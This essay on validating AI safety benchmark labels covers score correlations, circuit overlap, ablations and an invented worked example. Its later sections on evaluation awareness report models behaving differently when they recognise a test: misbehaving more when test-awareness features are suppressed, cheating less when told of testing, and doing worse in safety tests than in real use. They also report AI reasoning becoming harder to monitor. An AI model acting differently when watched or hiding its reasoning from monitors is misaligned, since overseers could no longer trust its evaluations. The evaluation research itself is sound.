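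Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control test, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. It ranged from making responses terse to making them longer, with more initiative, explanation and examples.

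But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern. The pattern explained 41% and 43% of the effects on four core safety behaviours in the two Gemma 3 models, and 60% in Qwen2.5 7B, which is less than it explained of the effects in general. So each model has both a broad pattern and many specific connections.

The part of the effect that extends across behaviours looks more like a change in style than in safety. A change that makes a model give shorter answers could raise or lower its scores on several safety benchmarks, depending on how each one treats short answers. An evaluator might mistake these score changes for evidence of a common safety mechanism, when they are closer to method variance, which comes from how the benchmarks measure safety.

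The simple equations also can't produce cases where two behaviours affect each other with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict such cases. At best, a version of it explained 23% of the variation in the effects. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal at all. A researcher therefore has to measure refusal to find out whether an intervention on sycophancy affects it, and has to test the reverse effect separately.

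### Side effects from general damage

A side effect can also mean that the intervention has made the model worse overall. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers to 50% of one set of prompts and refuses 80% of the harmful requests in another. An intervention then turns a random fifth of all its answers into repetitive nonsense. These answers are neither sycophantic nor refusals, so the sycophancy rate falls to 40% and the refusal rate to 64%. If the second benchmark instead counts every answer without usable harmful help as safe, its score rises from 80% to 84%. Depending on the scoring, a researcher could report either a trade-off between sycophancy and refusal or an improvement in both, even though neither behaviour's mechanism had changed.

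Wang and colleagues guarded against this by counting repetitive and unclear answers separately and rejecting checkpoints where they made up more than 4.5% of answers on the sycophancy test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* likewise avoided the strongest steering of a Qwen model, where changes in behaviour became hard to distinguish from collapse.

Siu and colleagues discarded any steering that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination often had more than twice the side effects. With it, average changes in reasoning scores stayed below 2 points, while those in social behaviours exceeded 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining effects on sycophancy. Subtler damage is still possible, because a model can answer short multiple-choice questions correctly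 even when steering has changed the tone and judgement of its long replies.

The choice of random control matters for the same reason. Ong and colleagues' random directions did almost nothing, while random features in the study by Wang and colleagues sometimes changed refusal as much as the sycophancy feature did. The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that a random direction mostly points where activations hardly vary, so it may have little effect on later layers. A random feature from a sparse autoencoder is a direction the model uses. If a sycophancy direction has a larger effect than random directions, that shows only that the model uses it too, and its effect could still be no larger than that of a random feature.

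## How could the test be run on a whole set of safety benchmarks?

To decide which labels in a table of safety scores to trust, an evaluator needs scores from many models and, for the same benchmarks, measurements of what happens inside some of those models.

1. Choose at least two benchmarks for each label, in different formats, and add neutral tasks in the same formats.
2. Write down what result would count against each label.
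3. Run everything on several dozen models and correlate the scores.
4. In several open models, find the components that matter for each benchmark and measure the overlap between every pair.
5. Silence each benchmark's components in turn and run all the benchmarks again.

Researchers have carried out most of these steps, but on different tasks and models.

| Part of the design | Who has done it | What is missing |
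|---|---|---|
| **Score correlations across labels and formats** | Desai and colleagues; Khan and Hadfield-Menell | Any internal evidence |
| **Varying format and ability separately inside models** | Kisako and colleagues | Safety tasks |
| **Two scoring methods, with ablations across tasks** | Li and Subramani | Safety tasks |
| **Overlap and ablation for sycophancy and lying** | Pandey | Several established benchmarks for each label |
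| **Effects of changing one behaviour on many others** | Ong and colleagues | Benchmarks whose labels could be tested |

None of these six studies covers the whole design, and their results can't simply be combined. For example, an overlap found on trivia questions in Gemma 2 2B doesn't explain why two refusal benchmarks rank 53 other models differently.

Writing down the conditions for failure is the step with the least precedent. The Mechanistic Validity project, which applies standards from measurement theory to research on circuits, covers this step in its 2026 specification, *Construct Validity*. According to the project, no known published circuit paper has set a numerical condition for failure in advance.

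### A cheap first look at the prompts

Before silencing anything, a researcher can check which internal features a benchmark's prompts activate. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders in five open models in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each prompt, then added up these averages across the benchmark. They divided each feature's total by the mean total for all features to get its *coverage*, so a coverage of 1 is average.

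They also gave each feature a performance score, the model's average score weighted by how active the feature was on each question. For example, if a feature has an activation of .8 on a question the model gets wrong and .2 on one it gets right, its score is (.8 × 0 + .2 × 1) / (.8 + .2) = .2.

In Llama 3.1 8B, nine of ten benchmarks on facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias missed at least 30% of the features. A feature for English football was among the best covered, and features for the assistant's own instructions and boundaries were among the worst. An evaluator could use the same method to check whether a supposed honesty benchmark strongly activates features for what the user hopes to hear. The method takes little compute, because the autoencoder adds roughly one extra calculation at a single layer.

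The performance scores are harder to interpret. One of the worst was for a feature labelled as the need to politely reject inappropriate requests, and Bohacek and colleagues take such results as evidence of a bias towards sycophancy. But none of the ten benchmarks specifically tests sycophancy or refusal. The low score means that the model did badly on questions that activated this feature, and those questions may have been hard for other reasons, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. A feature can also be active without affecting the answer. Coverage can therefore suggest which label to doubt, but testing that doubt requires an intervention.

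### An invented example

Suppose a researcher takes two benchmarks for each of the labels honesty, sycophancy and refusal. For each label, one benchmark has the model choose between two given replies ("choice"), and the other has it write its own ("written"). The six benchmarks form 15 pairs, 3 with the same label and 12 with different labels. The researcher has scores from 40 models and internal measurements from one of them.

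The numbers in this example are invented. Overlap is the Jaccard index for the two benchmarks' sets of attention heads. For the baseline, the researcher measures each benchmark's overlap with geography questions in the other benchmark's format and averages the two. For the cross-effects, the researcher silences the heads for the benchmark named first and divides the change in the second benchmark's score by the change in the first's, then swaps the benchmarks and repeats the process. Before dividing, the researcher subtracts the effect of silencing random heads from each change.

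| Pair | Score correlation | Overlap | Baseline overlap | Cross-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty (choice), honesty (written)** | .45 | .20 | .16 | 5%, 8% |
| **Sycophancy (choice), sycophancy (written)** | .55 | .44 | .15 | 60%, 55% |
| **Refusal (choice), refusal (written)** | .60 | .42 | .17 | 65%, 50% |
| **Honesty (written), sycophancy (written)** | .62 | .58 | .26 | 70%, 60% |
| **Honesty (written), sycophancy (choice)** | .50 | .41 | .16 | 55%, 50% |
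| **Honesty (choice), sycophancy (choice)** | .50 | .37 | .35 | 4%, 6% |

In the other nine pairs, the overlap is within .05 of the baseline and the cross-effects are below 10%.

The test starts with the correlations between benchmark scores across models. With 40 models, a correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval from about .22 to .70, which contains every correlation in the table. Based on the scores alone, honesty and sycophancy could be one construct or two, and no benchmark stands out as mislabelled.

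The next step is to subtract the baseline from the overlap. The honesty benchmark and the sycophancy benchmark that use the choice format have an overlap of .37, nearly twice the .20 between the two honesty benchmarks. But geography questions in that format give a baseline of .35, so almost all of the .37 comes from choosing between replies. The overlap between the two sycophancy benchmarks exceeds its baseline by .29, and the overlap between the two refusal benchmarks exceeds its baseline by .25, even though the benchmarks in each pair have different formats. For the two honesty benchmarks, the difference is only .04.

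The written honesty benchmark does overlap with sycophancy, however. Its overlap exceeds the baseline by .32 with written sycophancy and by .25 with sycophancy in the choice format. The .25 is more informative because those two benchmarks share neither a label nor a format.

The ablations give the same result. Silencing the heads for written honesty changes the choice-format sycophancy score 55% as much as it changes the written honesty score, but changes the other honesty score only 8% as much. In this model, the written honesty benchmark therefore works like a third sycophancy benchmark.

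The researcher rereads its prompts and finds that each one mentions a user who hopes for a particular answer, so every lie is also a way of pleasing the user. To check whether this explains the overlap with sycophancy, the researcher rewrites the prompts so that the lie serves an employer and the user has no preference. If the user's hopes caused the overlap, it should drop to about the baseline.

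The other honesty benchmark may measure factual knowledge instead of honesty. It shares little with any of the other five benchmarks, but one would expect the same of a test of factual knowledge. The researcher should compare it with a quiz in the same format that gives the model no reason to lie.

### Why the controls are needed

Without the geography questions, the researcher would have wrongly concluded that honesty and sycophancy share a mechanism in the choice format. Using two formats for each label guards against the same mistake when benchmarks do share a label.

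The researcher also needs a split-half check, because an overlap of .20 between the honesty benchmarks would mean little if two halves of the written prompts overlapped by only .25. If the halves' component scores correlate at .60, a standard formula from psychometrics gives an estimated reliability of (2 × .60) / (1 + .60) = .75 for the full set of prompts. If the reliability is too low, the researcher can add prompts.

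A second scoring method helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The Mechanistic Validity project accepts activation patching paired with a classifier that uses only the model's weights, but rejects zero ablation paired with mean ablation because both intervene on the model in similar ways. It sets a minimum Jaccard index of .5 between the two methods' circuits. The project estimates that circuits for choosing the right name in a sentence reach about .67. But for matching a verb to its subject, a circuit found from weights had almost no overlap with one found by attribution patching.

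The project also turns Campbell and Fiske's matrix into a test of circuits, with tasks as the constructs and ways of finding circuits as the methods. Two methods should agree more about one task than about different tasks. As a formula, for tasks *i* and *j* and methods *a* and *b*:

r(*i* by *a*, *i* by *b*) > r(*i* by *a*, *j* by *b*)

The formula makes the easier of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, because its right-hand side varies both task and method. The project's explanation of the formula describes the harder comparison, in which different tasks share a method. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks fail the harder comparison badly, because they depended more on the scoring method than on the task. The two scoring methods both use gradients, so they probably would not count as independent under the project's rules.

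To measure how specific a circuit is, the project proposes a *selectivity ratio*:

*S* = (*F*(own task) − *F*(other task)) / *F*(own task)

Here *F* is faithfulness. A sycophancy circuit that preserves .80 of sycophancy and .60 of another behaviour has a ratio of .25, which the project classes as moderate. The other behaviour should be closely related to the first, because almost any circuit looks specific when the comparison is with an unrelated behaviour. For sycophancy, accepting a user's true correction would be a better comparison than adding numbers.

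Random ablations, matched to the silenced heads as in Pandey's study, guard against mistaking general damage to the model for a shared mechanism. The researcher also needs to fix the predictions before running the test because there are many comparisons. If each of the 12 pairs with different labels independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46%.

The project requires each prediction to specify a measure, a threshold and a dataset. For the written honesty benchmark, the prediction could be that the label fails if the overlap with the other honesty benchmark is less than .10 above the baseline on prompts the researcher didn't use to find the heads.

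### What an ablation would establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to explain how different kinds of evidence support different claims. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that the intervention works on the prompts tested. But refusal may also depend on other mechanisms, and the intervention may not work on new jailbreaks. To claim that a change would have stopped a particular jailbreak, the researcher needs evidence about that prompt.

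By this standard, the cross-effects in the invented table support a claim about six benchmarks in one model, but they don't establish that the silenced heads are *the* mechanism of sycophancy.

Even the narrower claim depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) list three for activation patching: that the chosen components include all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the measured score reflects the property of interest. All three matter for the 5% and 8% cross-effects between the honesty benchmarks. If dormant heads took over when the researcher ablated the originals, the two benchmarks could share a mechanism that the ablation missed. And if the model stopped lying but became evasive, a score that counts evasion as honesty would not distinguish this from the model becoming honest.

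Lin and Liu want papers to state such assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, and half treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. The ten papers weren't a random sample. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full text. The recommendation is still sound, because the same ablation can support opposite conclusions depending on whether backup heads exist.

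### When the shared component detects a test

A model can represent that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If this affects its answers, benchmarks for honesty, sycophancy and refusal could depend on the same components even if they have nothing else in common.

There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its answers. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and was less likely to mention that it was being tested. If a researcher silenced such a component, several safety scores could fall together, and the result would look like a common safety mechanism.

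The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how easily monitors can catch misbehaving AI systems, often by reading the systems' written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. Counting how often a model mentions a test may therefore become a worse measure of whether it recognises that it is being tested.

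*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness, using internal readouts to check whether Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. A judge model found this in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

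Subtracting a baseline of neutral questions may not remove this signal. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI reports that during a capabilities-focused stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests on which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. If the internal signal follows the same pattern, geography questions won't activate it, and it will remain in the overlap after the researcher subtracts the baseline. Reasoning about grading and oversight in general increased on both kinds of test, so subtracting the baseline could remove some of that.

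Paired prompts give some protection, because a signal that is equally strong in both prompts cancels out. That could work for a sycophancy pair that differs only in which answer the user prefers. It works less well for refusal, because researchers usually compare harmful requests with harmless ones, and a request for bomb instructions looks much more like a test than a request for a cake recipe does.

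A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may affect its score more than its awareness of being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the test's objective shifted their scores substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong.

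peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems to have found the opposite. Adding one line about testing to a task that tempts models to cheat cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. But the line stated that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which gives away part of the objective. The two results may therefore be compatible, though peralice calls the work very tentative.

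If models respond to the objective they infer, test awareness could make benchmarks look more similar or more distinct than they are. Two honesty benchmarks might overlap because the model recognises both as honesty tests, even if different mechanisms produce its lies. An honesty benchmark and a sycophancy benchmark might look distinct only because the model recognises them as different kinds of test.

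The best control is a neutral task that looks like a safety test, such as a geography question set in a story about an AI safety review board. The researcher can also find a direction for test awareness, remove it and check whether the overlap between benchmarks remains. However, *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that nobody can validate a probe for test awareness without data from real use.

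Real conversations would also make better prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that uses anonymised conversations with an earlier model to predict how a new one would behave. But OpenAI notes in a related post that outside evaluators generally can't see users' private conversations, so most researchers couldn't use this method.

### Access, cost and long tasks

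Outsiders can correlate the scores of closed models, but only someone with the weights can measure how much the components used for different benchmarks overlap, or turn off attention heads. The developers of closed models could run the full test and publish the results. Everyone else has to use open models, and a benchmark label that fails the test in Llama 3.1 8B may pass it in a larger closed model with different training.

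The ablations take the most work. With six benchmarks, the researcher silences one set of heads per benchmark and tests the model on all six each time, for 36 runs. Ten random sets to match each of the six add another 360. For the 39 safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues collected, the same plan needs 1,521 runs plus 15,210 random controls for every model. Joshi and colleagues also point out that people may have to label the outputs. One sensible way to reduce the work is to measure coverage and overlap for all the benchmarks, then run ablations only on the pairs with high overlap and a random sample of pairs. The random sample is needed because testing only pairs with high overlap would miss mechanisms that the overlap measure had failed to detect.

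Long agent tasks cause a different problem, because overlap measurements need matched runs and two runs diverge as soon as the agent takes a different action. Each test in Hsu and Arnesen's study depends on how the agent responds to a warning or obstacle, which suggests a partial solution. A researcher could keep everything before the warning or obstacle the same, then compare the agent's next action with and without it. This would miss behaviour that builds up over many steps, such as an agent gradually concealing a mistake.

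Comparing components between models is harder still. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis with Gemma's features instead of Llama's, they found similar themes, but the features didn't match one to one. For example, the closest Gemma match to a Llama feature for explaining how long something takes was a broader feature for dates and number sequences.

Running the test separately in each model and counting the results avoids the matching. If the written honesty benchmark overlaps more with sycophancy than with honesty in nine models out of ten, its label is probably wrong in general. If this happens in only four, the benchmark may measure different things in different models, and ranking all ten by their scores would be misleading.
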